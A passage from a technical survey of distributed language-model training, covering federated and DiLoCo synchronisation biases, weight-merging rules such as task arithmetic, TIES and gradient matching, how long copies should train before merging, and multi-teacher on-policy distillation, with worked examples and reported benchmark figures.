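| FedLin | 0 | 2 and 2, in two exchanges | Extra local steps may be wasted |

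Unreliable connections also change the shares. *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* (Weng, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows that a copy's effective share is proportional to its number of steps multiplied by the fraction of its uploads that arrive. If half of B's uploads fail, the example settles near 0.67 with small steps. FedNova would then move it to −0.33, because dividing by the number of steps doesn't correct for the missing uploads. The paper's method, FedACS, corrects for both unequal step counts and missing uploads by changing how often the server selects each copy.

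Most published tests of these methods used small image classifiers, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Sun and Tao report one comparison in which 100 copies learned to sort photographs into 100 classes. The server selected ten copies to train in each round, and most copies had examples of only some classes. FedAvg reached 42.6% accuracy and SCAFFOLD reached 44.4%.

### Adaptive optimizers on each copy

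Adam and similar optimizers, which are standard for language models, scale each weight's gradient according to the size of its recent gradients. If the server applies Adam to the averaged gradient, the copies share one set of scalings. But if each copy runs Adam on its own data, the scalings differ, which causes a bias even when every copy takes the same number of steps.

Suppose A and B are at the correct minimum, w = 0, with gradients of 1 and −1. A's optimizer multiplies its gradient by 1 and B's by 0.5. The scaled gradients are 1 and −0.5, and their average is 0.25 instead of 0, so the model moves away from the minimum. If the scalings stay the same, the model settles at w = −1/3, even with smaller steps, because that point minimises a loss in which A counts twice as much as B.

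Sun and Tao give an exact formula for the bias. If Pᵢ is copy i's scaling, gᵢ is its gradient, and P̄ and ḡ are the averages of these using the shares pᵢ, then

Σ pᵢPᵢgᵢ − P̄ḡ = Σ pᵢ(Pᵢ − P̄)(gᵢ − ḡ).

The right-hand side is the covariance between the copies' scalings and their gradients. In the example, the average scaling is 0.75 and the average gradient is 0, so the two terms are 0.25 × 1 and −0.25 × −1, which average to 0.25. The covariance is zero if all the copies have the same scaling or the same gradient. Copies pretraining on random samples of one dataset largely avoid this bias because their gradients are similar on average, but copies that learn from different users or tasks may not.

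The same paper tested the effect of local scalings in a controlled experiment. Twelve copies with different quadratic losses took one step per round for 100 rounds, and the researchers repeated this on 20 sets of losses. With only local scalings, an average of 45% of the initial excess loss remained. Replacing half of each local scaling with the shared average reduced this to 6%, and using only the shared average removed almost all of the excess loss.

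For neural networks, Sun and Tao describe a compromise called FedLADA, in which each copy mixes its own Adam direction with the direction of the last global update. In an image classification test, copies running Adam without this correction reached 98% accuracy on the training data in 575 rounds but never reached the target of 84% on test data. FedLADA took 765 rounds to reach the same training accuracy but reached the test target. The weights in the mixture need tuning. On a harder dataset, accuracy was 34% with only local directions, 42% when the local direction had a weight of 5%, and 30% when it had a weight of 1%. Accuracy probably fell at 1% because the copies were mostly repeating an old direction.

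### Naming the operation to preserve

Sun and Tao treat all these errors as violations of the same principle, that local training should preserve the global operation that will use its results. To apply the principle, the owner has to name that operation and work out what it would produce with full information. For FedAvg, the operation is the average of the local updates, and the ideal result is a step along the gradient of the intended loss. The actual result differs from the ideal one by a random error and a systematic error. Smaller steps reduce the harm from the random error, but the systematic error can persist however small the steps are.

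The principle does not require the copies to agree. In the two-copy example, the gradients at w = 0 should be 1 and −1, and a method that forced them to be equal would rule out the correct solution.

The right operation is harder to identify for some training methods. Sharpness-aware minimisation, for instance, looks for weights where the loss stays low even after the worst possible small change to them. At w = 0, with changes of up to 0.4, the worst average loss is 0.58 if the same change applies to both A and B, and 0.98 if each copy's worst change is applied separately. The shared change gives the right measure if the owner will deploy a single model, since any change to its weights would affect all its users.

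Sun and Tao recommend using a correction only if theory or a controlled experiment connects the error it reduces to the result the owner cares about. Reducing disagreement between copies is not enough. FedInit starts each copy slightly away from the shared weights, in the direction opposite to where that copy finished last time. A parameter β sets the distance. The following results are from image classification with 10 of 100 copies active in each round.

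| β | Disagreement between copies at the end | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | 0.815 | 67.5% |
| 0 | 0.855 | 72.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.875 | 72.8% |
| 0.10 | 0.760 | 76.0% |

Changing β from 0 to −0.10 reduced both disagreement and accuracy, while changing it to 0.01 slightly increased both. An owner who judged these settings by disagreement alone would have chosen −0.10 over 0 and lost five percentage points of accuracy.

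### DiLoCo and language models

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, adapted this approach to language models in 2023. It has an inner loop and an outer loop. In the inner loop, each copy takes H steps with AdamW, a version of Adam. In the outer loop, the server averages the local updates into a single update, Δ, and applies Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total B of past updates:

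B ← μB + Δ, then w ← w + η(Δ + μB).

Here μ is the momentum setting (often 0.9) and η is the outer learning rate. Updates that keep pointing the same way build up in B and produce larger steps, while those that keep reversing mostly cancel out. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the outer loop just averages the copies' weights, as in FedAvg.

Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, measured how much this reduces quality. They trained models of 178 million and 512 million parameters and synchronised the copies every 30 steps. For each model, the total amount of training data was the same however many copies shared it. The table shows the loss on held-out text.

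| | Synchronised every step | 1 copy | 8 copies | 32 copies | 64 copies | 128 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 178M parameters | 2.881 | 2.869 | 2.950 | 3.077 | 3.195 | 3.355 |
| 512M parameters | 2.633 | 2.630 | 2.675 | 2.767 | 2.863 | Not run |

DiLoCo with one copy slightly beats ordinary training, so the outer momentum helps even when there is nothing to combine. The loss rises steadily with the number of copies. Some of this rise may come from noisier local gradients rather than from averaging, because the copies split a batch of fixed size. With 128 copies, each copy of the smaller model trains on only about 4,000 tokens per step, which makes its gradients very noisy.

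Larger models lose less performance, at least with few copies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026) reports that models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, each trained by eight copies, matched ordinary training on benchmarks. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks and 58.8% on vision benchmarks, compared with 70.1% and 58.7% for ordinary training.

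Decoupled DiLoCo also lets copies continue when others slow down or fail. It divides the weights into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step, so each fragment is synchronised once every 24 steps. The copies keep training during the exchange. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could resize itself after failures.

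The server can proceed as soon as one copy has reported, but waiting briefly for others produces a much better model. In a test on a mix of faster and slower chips, a short wait raised the average score on vision benchmarks from 25.7% to 37.0%. Waiting for all eight copies raised it to 37.6% but left the chips idle 16% of the time.

Decoupled DiLoCo weights each copy's update by the number of tokens it processed, multiplied by its tokens per step. A copy on faster hardware that takes twice as many steps of the same size gets twice the weight. This is harmless when all the copies draw on the same mixture of data. But if each copy trained on a different language or on data from different users, the training objective would shift towards the data on the fastest hardware.

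### Merging rules in place of the average

Many rules exist for merging finished fine-tuned models in a single operation, and a DiLoCo server could apply one at every synchronisation instead of averaging. Horoi and colleagues tried five of them with eight copies of the 178-million-parameter model, without outer momentum. Plain averaging gave a loss of 2.990.

- TIES, which drops small changes and ignores those whose sign the majority opposes, gave 2.997. DARE, which drops changes at random and enlarges the rest, gave 2.993. Both did worse the more they dropped.
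- TSV-M, which tries to remove overlap between the copies' updates, gave 3.160.
- Iso-C gave 2.929. A related rule, Iso-CTS, gave 2.986 at much greater computing cost.

Iso-C treats the combined update to each weight matrix as a set of independent directions, each with a strength (its singular value), and replaces every strength with their average. Almost all the benefit came from weakening the strongest directions. IsoLoCo, which adds outer momentum to Iso-C, reduced the loss from 2.950 to 2.889 with eight copies and from 3.355 to 3.160 with 128. With eight copies of a 1-billion-parameter model, the reduction was smaller, from 2.450 to 2.421.

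Douillard and colleagues found the opposite. In their system, both plain averaging and a rule of their own beat TIES and Iso-C. They suggest that these merging rules suit models that have trained for a long time on different data, whereas the copies in their system synchronise part of the model at almost every step. Tuning may also matter, because Iso-C shrinks the combined update, and for the merging rules Horoi and colleagues had to try outer learning rates above the usual range. Given this disagreement, Iso-C is worth testing for runs with many copies but is not a safe default.

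Douillard and colleagues developed radial-directional averaging to address a simpler problem. The copies' updates are almost at right angles to each other, so the average of M updates is only about 1/√M as long as each one, or a quarter as long with 16 copies. Their rule averages the lengths and directions separately, which keeps the length about the same however many copies take part. Using it for all weights except the embeddings, which represent individual tokens, made little difference to text scores with eight copies but raised them from 52.7% to 54.5% with 16.

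### Late updates and different data

When copies work at different speeds and the server doesn't wait, slow copies send updates computed from old weights. If the copies also train on different data, these late updates may conflict with what the model has since learned. *HeLoCo* (Al Asif, Diem and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five copies of a 15-million-parameter model, each training on a different language and taking 80 steps between exchanges.

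HeLoCo compares each weight matrix in a late update with the outer momentum, which shows where the model has been heading. It keeps matrices that point in a similar direction. If a matrix points the opposite way, HeLoCo reduces only the opposing component. If a matrix is nearly at right angles to the momentum, HeLoCo turns it slightly towards the momentum. The table shows losses after the same amount of training. MLA is an earlier method that adjusts the whole update at once.

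| Seconds per step for the five copies | HeLoCo | MLA | Waiting for every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 6.50 | 6.63 | 6.62 |
| 1, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6.98 | 7.22 | 6.62 |
| 1, 1, 15, 15, 15 | 7.36 | 7.29 | 6.62 |
| 1, 15, 15, 15, 15 | 7.64 | 7.78 | 6.62 |

Waiting for every copy gave a much better model when several copies were very slow, but it took longer. Given the same amount of time, HeLoCo had the lower loss in every row except the last, where the two were almost equal. These models are tiny and their losses are high, so the differences may not be the same size in large models.

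Correcting the direction of late updates doesn't restore each copy's intended share. In one experiment, the copy training on English was the fastest and supplied 58% of the updates, while the two slowest copies together supplied 12%. HeLoCo helped some of the slower languages more, improving on MLA by 0.24 for French and 0.02 for English, but the model still trained mostly on English. The researchers also tried giving slow copies fewer steps per update, so that every copy supplied about a fifth of the updates. This equalises the number of updates but not the amount of training in each one. An owner who wants equal shares also has to divide each update by its number of steps, as FedNova does, or give slow copies more time.

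### Choosing the synchronisation interval

The best interval depends on how long an exchange takes and how much a longer interval reduces quality. Suppose each training step takes two seconds and each exchange takes a minute, during which the copies wait. Horoi and colleagues measured the losses below for DiLoCo with eight copies of the 178-million-parameter model.

| Steps between exchanges | Average time per step | Loss |
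|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4.0 seconds | 2.950 |
| 60 | 3.0 seconds | 2.957 |
| 120 | 2.5 seconds | 2.976 |
| 240 | 2.25 seconds | 3.008 |

Increasing the interval from 30 steps to 60 saves a quarter of the time and raises the loss by 0.007. Going from 120 to 240 saves only a tenth of the time and raises the loss by 0.032. In this case, 60 or 120 would be reasonable. The number of copies affects the loss more than the interval does. Increasing the interval eightfold, from 30 steps to 240, raised the loss by 0.058, whereas increasing the number of copies eightfold, from eight to 64, raised it by 0.245. IsoLoCo's advantage over DiLoCo shrank as the interval grew, from 0.061 at 30 steps to 0.017 at 240.

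Compressing the updates often saves time with less harm to the model than a longer interval between updates. Douillard and colleagues found that sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by only 0.09%, but sending 2 bits raised it by 32%. Sending updates in the background also removes most of the waiting. A longer interval is worth considering if the links are still too slow after both changes.

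The interval can change during training. Learning rates usually fall during a run, so later steps are smaller and the copies drift apart more slowly. One rule makes the interval proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate, so halving the rate makes the interval four times as long.

*AutoLoCo* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts the interval according to measured drift, trying a longer one when drift is low and shortening it when drift is high. It also adjusts the outer optimizer, because each update from a longer interval represents more training. If an interval contains twice as much training as usual, a momentum setting of 0.9 becomes 0.9², or 0.81, so that old updates fade as much as they would over two normal intervals. AutoLoCo needed 27% fewer synchronisations than DiLoCo and had a slightly lower average training loss.

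When copies train on different data, the owner should start with a short interval between synchronisations and lengthen it only while the loss on each copy's kind of data stays close to the loss under more frequent synchronisation.

### Quantities that reveal drift

AutoLoCo uses two measurements, which cost almost nothing because the server needs only a few numbers from each exchange. The first, D, is the average squared length of the local updates. The second is coherence,

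C = N × (squared length of the average update) / D,

where N is the number of copies. It is N if all the updates are identical, 1 if they are equally long and at right angles to each other, and 0 if they cancel completely. The near-right angles that Douillard and colleagues observed mean that C is close to 1 in normal pretraining on shared data. A value well below 1 means that the copies are undoing each other's work.

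Updates should cancel at a correct minimum, so low coherence is not always a fault. But in the example with one step against ten, the local updates also cancel at w = 0.73, where the model has settled in the wrong place. To tell the two situations apart, the owner can have every copy compute a gradient at the shared weights, without taking any local steps, and average these gradients using the intended shares. At w = 0.73, A's gradient is 1.73 and B's is −0.27, so the average is 0.73. At a correct minimum it would be 0. This check takes one extra exchange and detects bias from unequal steps, drift and local optimizers. With real data, the copies need large batches because noise can hide a small bias.

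The owner should also record each copy's number of steps, tokens, failed uploads and delays, because these show whether its effective share still matches the intended one. Sun and Tao advise noting which copies took part in each measurement and when, since disagreement at the start of a round means something different from disagreement at the end. The loss on each copy's kind of data is the most direct evidence. If it rises on one copy's data while the average loss falls, that copy probably has too small a share.

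## Merging the weights of copies that have grown apart

Copies that frequently synchronise their weights stay close to each other, but copies that train separately to the end have to be merged in one step, usually by someone who doesn't have all their training data. The common merging rules all take the weights the copies started from and add some fraction of each copy's changes. The right fraction depends on whether the copies learned the same things or different ones, and how well merging works depends on how long they trained.

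### The merging rules

Let θ₀ be the weights all the copies started from and θᵢ the weights of copy i. The copy's task vector is the difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀.

**Plain averaging** takes the mean of the copies' weights, which amounts to adding the mean task vector to the shared start:

θ = (θ₁ + … + θₙ)/n = θ₀ + (τ₁ + … + τₙ)/n.

**Task arithmetic** adds the task vectors together and multiplies them by a coefficient λ:

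θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ).

If λ is 1, every change is added in full, and if λ is 1/n, the result is the plain average. Each copy can also have its own coefficient.

**TIES** tries to stop the copies' changes from cancelling out. *TIES-Merging* (2023) introduced the method, and *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) gives the full formula. TIES first sets all but the largest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes, notes the sign of the total, and averages only the changes that have that sign:

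θ = θ₀ + λ × (sum of the agreeing changes)/(number of agreeing changes).

Suppose four copies change a weight by 0.6, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.01. Trimming removes the 0.01, and the other three add up to 0.7, so TIES chooses the positive sign. Because the sign depends on the total size of the changes, one large change can outweigh several small ones. TIES then averages 0.6 and 0.4 to get 0.5, whereas plain averaging of all four changes gives about 0.18. Published versions differ in this last step. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) gives a formula that divides by the number of all copies, which produces 0.25 here. A coefficient tuned for one version will therefore be wrong for the other.

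**Fisher merging**, from Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, takes a weighted average separately for each position in the network:

θ = (λ₁F₁θ₁ + … + λₙFₙθₙ)/(λ₁F₁ + … + λₙFₙ).

The coefficients λᵢ set the importance of each copy as a whole. Fᵢ is the Fisher information, the average squared gradient of the log probability of the copy's outputs. It is large when a small change to the weight would change those outputs a lot. Matena and Raffel tested the rule on sets of five language models fine-tuned on the same data. The merged models were clearly better than plain weight averages and about as accurate as running all five models and averaging their outputs, with a fifth of the computation.

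Calculating the Fisher information can be slow. In *Fishers for Free?*, Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) needed about eight hours to do it for a merge of eight copies. They found that reusing the running average of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training worked about as well and took almost no extra computation. It worked less well when the copies had not trained long enough to build up a good average.

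### When to add and when to average

We can derive the correct coefficients if we treat what each copy knows about the best weights as a Gaussian distribution. Let the prior have mean θ₀ and precision Λ₀, and let copy i's posterior have mean θᵢ and precision Λᵢ. If the copies' data are separate, the right combination is the multiplicative pool. For Gaussians, its precision Λ and mean θ are given by:

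Λ = Λ₁ + … + Λₙ − (n − 1)Λ₀

Λθ = Λ₁θ₁ + … + Λₙθₙ − (n − 1)Λ₀θ₀

Subtracting Λθ₀ from both sides of the equation for the mean leaves Λ(θ − θ₀) = Λ₁τ₁ + … + Λₙτₙ. The pooled mean is therefore

θ = θ₀ + (Λ₁/Λ)τ₁ + … + (Λₙ/Λ)τₙ.

Each task vector's coefficient is that copy's precision divided by the pooled precision.

In an example with a single weight, the prior has a mean of 0 and a precision of 1. Copy A observes the value 2 and copy B observes 4, each with a precision of 1. Copy A's posterior mean is 1, copy B's is 2, and both posteriors have a precision of 2. The pooled precision is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so each coefficient is 2/3 and the pooled mean is 2/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 2. A single model trained on both observations would also reach (0 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2. Plain averaging gives 1.5 because it counts the prior twice. Adding the task vectors gives 3 because each copy's shift was computed as if its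 observation were the only one.

More generally, if each of n copies has data d times as precise as the prior, the coefficient is (1 + d)/(1 + nd).

| Precision of each copy's data, relative to the prior | Coefficient with 2 copies | Coefficient with 8 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

Adding the copies' changes to a weight is nearly right when each copy has only weak evidence about it, and averaging them is nearly right when each copy's data would be enough to determine the weight. Adding is exactly right when only one copy has any evidence about the weight, because the other copies leave it where it was, and averaging eight copies would keep only an eighth of the change. The summed changes therefore need a coefficient near 1 when the copies learned unrelated skills, and near 1/n when n copies learned the same thing.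 Real copies usually do some of both, so no single coefficient suits every weight.

The copies may also have different amounts of evidence. If copy B had made nine observations instead of one, and they averaged 4, its posterior mean would be 3.6 and the exact pool would be 38/11, or about 3.45.

| Rule | One observation each | One for A, nine for B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact pool | 2 | 3.45 |
| Plain averaging | 1.5 | 2.3 |
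| Adding task vectors | 3 | 4.6 |
| Fisher merging, using the precision of the data | 1.5 | 3.34 |

Fisher merging corrects most of the error caused by unequal evidence. It doesn't correct for counting the prior more than once, so when the copies have equal evidence, it gives the same answer as plain averaging.

Adding task vectors also resembles pooling the copies' outputs. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) points out that it has the same formula as a multiplicative pool, which adds each copy's change in log probabilities to the original model's log probabilities. The two methods would give the same model if log probabilities changed in proportion to the weights. In a neural network this is roughly true only for small changes.

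### Gradient mismatch

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, arrive at the same coefficients without starting from probabilities. They compare the merged model with a target θ*, the model that would result from fine-tuning the shared start on all the data at once. They assume that fine-tuning minimises a copy's loss, ℓᵢ, plus a penalty of (H₀/2)(θ − θ₀)² for moving away from the shared start. At the end of training the two forces balance, so H₀τᵢ = −∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ). The target balances the penalty against all the losses together. Combining these conditions gives the error of simply adding the task vectors:

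θ* − (θ₀ + τ₁ + … + τₙ) = −(1/H₀) × Σ [∇ℓᵢ(θ*) − ∇ℓᵢ(θᵢ)].

The expression in square brackets, the gradient mismatch, is the difference between the slope of a copy's loss at the target and its slope where the copy stopped. In the one-weight example, copy A's loss is (θ − 2)²/2, which has a slope of −1 where A stopped and 0 at the target. Copy B stopped at the target, 2, so its mismatch is zero. The total mismatch is 1, which equals the amount by which adding overshoots the target.

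The target is unknown, so Daheim and colleagues estimate the mismatch from the curvature of each copy's loss, Hᵢ. This gives

θ = θ₀ + Σ (H₀ + Hᵢ)/(H₀ + H₁ + … + Hₙ) × τᵢ.

Since H₀ + Hᵢ is the precision of copy i's posterior, this is the Gaussian formula again. They also prove that the target is the most probable value under the multiplicative pool of the copies' posteriors. This pool has the same form as the Bayesian committee machine, which Tresp introduced in 2000 to combine models trained on separate data. The merging formula is exact if the losses are quadratic, but for neural networks it is an approximation that should get worse as the copies move further from the target.

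In one experiment, researchers trained the language model RoBERTa to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then fine-tuned four copies on other collections of reviews and comments. The table shows average accuracy over all five datasets.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One model trained on all the data | 95.0% |
| Gradient matching | 94.5% |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient tuned on the test data | 94.4% |
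| Fisher merging | 94.3% |
| TIES | 94.2% |
| Plain averaging | 94.1% |
| Task arithmetic, coefficient of 1 | 91.8% |

These copies had all learned much the same skill, so adding their full task vectors overshot, as the derivation predicts. The other methods differ by at most 0.4 points. The main advantage of gradient matching here is that it needed no tuning.

The same approach can remove something a model has learned by subtracting a task vector. Daheim and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a 780-million-parameter dialogue model on made-up answers and subtracted the resulting task vector. This reduced the rate of hallucinated replies from 31.5% to 11.8%, and correcting for gradient mismatch reduced it to 8.8%.

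### Why a shared start matters

Weight averaging works only if the loss stays low between the copies. To check this for two copies, we can measure the loss of mixtures of their weights, (1 − α)θ_A + αθ_B, as α goes from 0 to 1. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) defines the loss barrier as the highest loss along this line minus the average of the losses at its two ends. If the barrier is close to zero, the copies are linearly mode connected. Song and Zheng subtract the higher of the two end losses instead. If the ends have losses of 0.5 and 0.9 and the peak is 1.0, the barrier is 0.3 by the first definition and 0.1 by the second, so barriers reported in different papers may not be comparable.

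Networks trained from separate random starts usually have high barriers between them, because their internal units end up in different orders. A layer of ten units can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways. Crisostomi describes an experiment by Frankle and colleagues that shows how much shared training it takes to avoid this. They copied a partly trained network, continued training both copies on the same data shuffled differently, and measured the barrier between them. For standard image models, copies that split after an early point in training remained linearly connected. Copies of a finished language model split much later, long after its pretraining.

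The distance between the copies also matters. Song and Zheng show that averaging the weights of two trained copies gives a model whose loss exceeds the average of the copies' losses by at most L/8 times the squared distance between their weights, where L is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the maximum possible excess.

Copies of one model rarely need to be aligned before their weights are merged. Models with no shared starting point can sometimes be merged if the units of one are first reordered to match the other's. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li, 2026) instead adjusts both models towards each other, using transformations that leave their outputs unchanged. This brought the loss barrier between them close to zero for medium-sized language models.

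A low barrier is evidence that averaging the copies is safe, but it provides little evidence about adding their task vectors. In the one-weight example, the line between the copies runs from 1 to 2, and adding the task vectors gives 3, well outside that range.

### How long copies can train before merging

Two studies found that stopping when each copy is best at its own task often doesn't produce the best merged model, but they disagree about whether copies should train for less time or more.

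Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, fine-tuned copies of an image model on eight tasks and copies of T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, on seven. They trained the copies for between 2 and 2,048 steps. With full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, most merging methods did best after about 256 steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the language copies improved from 78.2% to 81.9% on their own tasks, but the merged models scored 2.4 to 4.6 points lower. Only plain averaging didn't get worse with longer training, but its best result was 65.2%, compared with 73.7% for task arithmetic.

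Horoi and colleagues argue that copies trained for longer merge worse because late training mostly memorises difficult examples. In the image experiments, the hardest tenth of the examples accounted for more than half of the total loss after the first 100 steps. Memorising them requires changes that are specific to each copy and conflict when merged. More than half of the examples that the merged models forgot were among the hardest 30%. Leaving the hardest examples out of training made the merged models worse, so the remedy is to keep all the data and stop earlier. When each language copy stopped training soon after its validation accuracy levelled off, at 269 steps on average, TIES reached 77.0%, compared with 72.2% after 2,048 steps.

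The losses were larger for copies trained with LoRA. With rank-8 adapters, TIES lost more than 16 points on the image tasks and 9.9 on the language tasks as training continued past the best point. The losses were smaller at higher ranks.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) got a different result with larger language models. They trained rank-16 LoRA adapters for mathematics, code, following instructions, multilingual questions and safety on versions of Qwen 3.5 with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. They measured training time as a multiple of the optimum, the number of steps that gave a copy its lowest validation loss. Plain averaging did best with copies whose training had stopped early, and it had lost 14 to 23 points by the time copies had trained for five times the optimum. TIES did best with copies trained for 1.5 to 3 times the optimum, or 3 to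 5 times for the largest model.

The barrier between copies rose throughout training but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the optimum. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that LoRA keeps the copies close enough to merge by restricting how their weights can change, and that TIES benefits from longer training because it filters out the noise each copy picks up. A barrier of 0.35 still matters, because with the usual language-model loss it means the typical probability of the correct token is about 30% lower. Plain averaging also got much worse while the barrier stayed moderate, so the barrier alone is not a reliable test of whether copies will merge well.

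They recommend training copies for two to five times the optimum and merging them with TIES or a variant. Their accuracy figures, averaged here over the four domains other than safety, only weakly support this.

| | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, each on its own domain, at the optimum | 32.5% | 42.2% | 59.2% |
| Plain averaging at the optimum | 20.6% | 33.5% | 48.1% |
| Task arithmetic at the optimum | 28.7% | 39.6% | 58.2% |
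| TIES at the optimum | 28.6% | 36.5% | 51.1% |
| TIES, best training time for each domain | 31.1% | 39.5% | 59.8% |
| Task arithmetic, best training time for each domain | 30.9% | 43.7% | 62.3% |

The last two rows are optimistic because they combine results from different merged models. Even so, the best TIES results for the 2- and 4-billion-parameter models are about the same as those from task arithmetic with ordinary training times. But task arithmetic's coefficient was chosen by a search, which may explain part of its advantage.

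For full fine-tuning, the evidence favours stopping early. Kozodoi and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which can move the weights in any direction, so their barrier figure should not be applied to it. For LoRA, the two studies conflict, possibly because Kozodoi and colleagues used a higher rank, larger models and a learning rate that never fell. It is safest to save several checkpoints of each copy and choose the training time by testing.

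### Predicting which copies will merge well

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mergeability*, looked for measurements that predict the result of a merge. They fine-tuned an image model on 20 tasks and measured 28 properties of each of the 190 possible pairs. They fitted a weighted sum of these properties to the accuracy of the merged models. On tasks left out of the fitting, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the size of the model.

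A large distance between the two copies' gradients was the most consistent sign that they would merge poorly, which agrees with Daheim and colleagues' account. Measuring that distance took only ten examples per task. Pairs also merged better when their task vectors were close together. How much most properties mattered depended on the merging method, and pairs that merged well with one method sometimes failed with another.

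Even a correlation of 0.7 accounts for only about half of the variation in results. These measurements can help an owner with many copies decide which to try merging first, but they can't replace testing the merged model.

### Unreliable gains in large language models

Much of the evidence for merging comes from image classifiers and small language models whose copies learned clearly separate tasks. Hitit and colleagues instead used four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and, for each, 12 fine-tuned versions that other people had published for various purposes. They merged random selections of each model's versions using six methods and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks.

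Only task arithmetic reliably produced models better than both the original and every version that went into the merge. The average improvement was generally less than 1%. The other methods mostly gave no notable improvement over the original model.

The settings partly explain this. For TIES, Hitit and colleagues kept only the largest 10% of changes and multiplied the result by 0.1, so the merged model could hardly differ from the original. Another method, Model Stock, stays closer to the shared starting model the more the copies' task vectors differ in direction, and doesn't move at all if they are at right angles. This approach makes sense if the differences are noise, but not if the copies have learned separate skills. The benchmarks also measured general ability, whereas an owner may care more about whether each copy's particular skill survives. Still, the study shows that merging a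 varied collection of copies is unlikely to make a language model better overall.

In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the data normally set aside for choosing coefficients are better used to train the merged model directly. Choosing coefficients on these data improved every method they tested, but training improved each one more. On nine image tasks, training raised accuracy by 9 to 20 points over merging with default coefficients, and it beat the best coefficients even with only one example of each class. Almost all of the improvement came from changes that no combination of task vectors could have produced. Training also worked on four language tasks with models of up to 4 billion parameters.

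On the image tasks, training the original model alone on these data gave better results than task arithmetic or TIES with tuned coefficients. A merged model was still a better starting point for the training than the original. An owner who can collect even a few labelled examples from every domain should therefore try training briefly after the merge, although this may change behaviour that the examples don't cover.

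### A procedure for merging

1. **Save what the merge will need.** Keep several checkpoints of each copy, including one from about when its validation accuracy levels off, and keep Adam's running averages. Set aside two groups of examples from every copy's domain, one for choosing settings and one for the final test.

2. **Compute the task vectors.** For LoRA, multiply each adapter's two thin matrices together before merging. Suppose each matrix is a single number, and one copy has 1 and 1 while another has −1 and −1. Both adapters change the weight by 1, but averaging the matrices separately gives 0 and 0, which removes a change that both copies made.

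3. **Measure the barrier between each pair of copies.** Evaluate mixtures at intervals of 0.1, using data from both domains. If the loss rises well above the losses at the two ends, try earlier checkpoints. If it still does, use the copies as teachers for a new model instead of merging them.

4. **Choose the coefficients on held-out data from every domain.** Trying ten values for each of eight copies would mean testing 100 million combinations. Start with one shared coefficient between 1/n and 1, then adjust the copies one at a time. Compare the result with gradient matching, which needs no search. If there is a short period of training after the merge, use only the examples set aside for choosing settings.

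5. **Stop if any domain falls too far.** Before testing, decide how much accuracy each domain can lose compared with its own copy. An average can hide a large loss. In Kozodoi and colleagues' merge of the 4-billion-parameter copies by task arithmetic, average accuracy was only one point below that of the separate copies, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 78.0% to 66.4%. The shared start had scored 61.6%, so the merge lost most of what the mathematics copy had learned. Small falls may be due to chance, since an accuracy of 66% measured on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points. If no setting keeps every domain within its limit, leave out the copy that causes the conflict or keep it as a separate model.

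## Distilling several specialists into one model

Distillation trains a student on the specialists' outputs, and it works even when their weights have moved too far apart to average. It needs more training than weight merging, which needs little or none. It also brings back the problem of pooling probabilities, because two specialists will often disagree about the next token.

Several labs' technical reports from 2026 describe the same method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Xiaomi introduced it in January, in the report on its MiMo-V2-Flash model. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the KwaiKAT team at the video company Kuaishou, also presents MOPD as the team's own method, but was published later, in the second half of the year.

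### How MOPD works

1. Train several specialists from one shared start, each on its own domain, usually by reinforcement learning.
2. Prepare the student. It comes from the same shared start, often with some fine-tuning on the specialists' answers.
3. Give the student a prompt and let it write a response.
4. Choose a teacher for that response, normally the specialist for the prompt's domain.
5. Run the teacher over the response. At each position, this gives the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far.
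6. Change the student's weights to reduce the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, averaged over the positions. Then return to step 3 with new prompts.

In steps 3 to 6, the teachers only score text that the student writes, so the student trains on the situations it will meet in use, including those that follow its own mistakes. Training only on the teachers' answers would leave out the situations that follow the student's mistakes.

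Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes a 314-billion-parameter model, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 501-billion-parameter model. Both were also trained with MOPD. The three designs differ in most details.

| | KAT-Coder-V2.5 | Motif 3 | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
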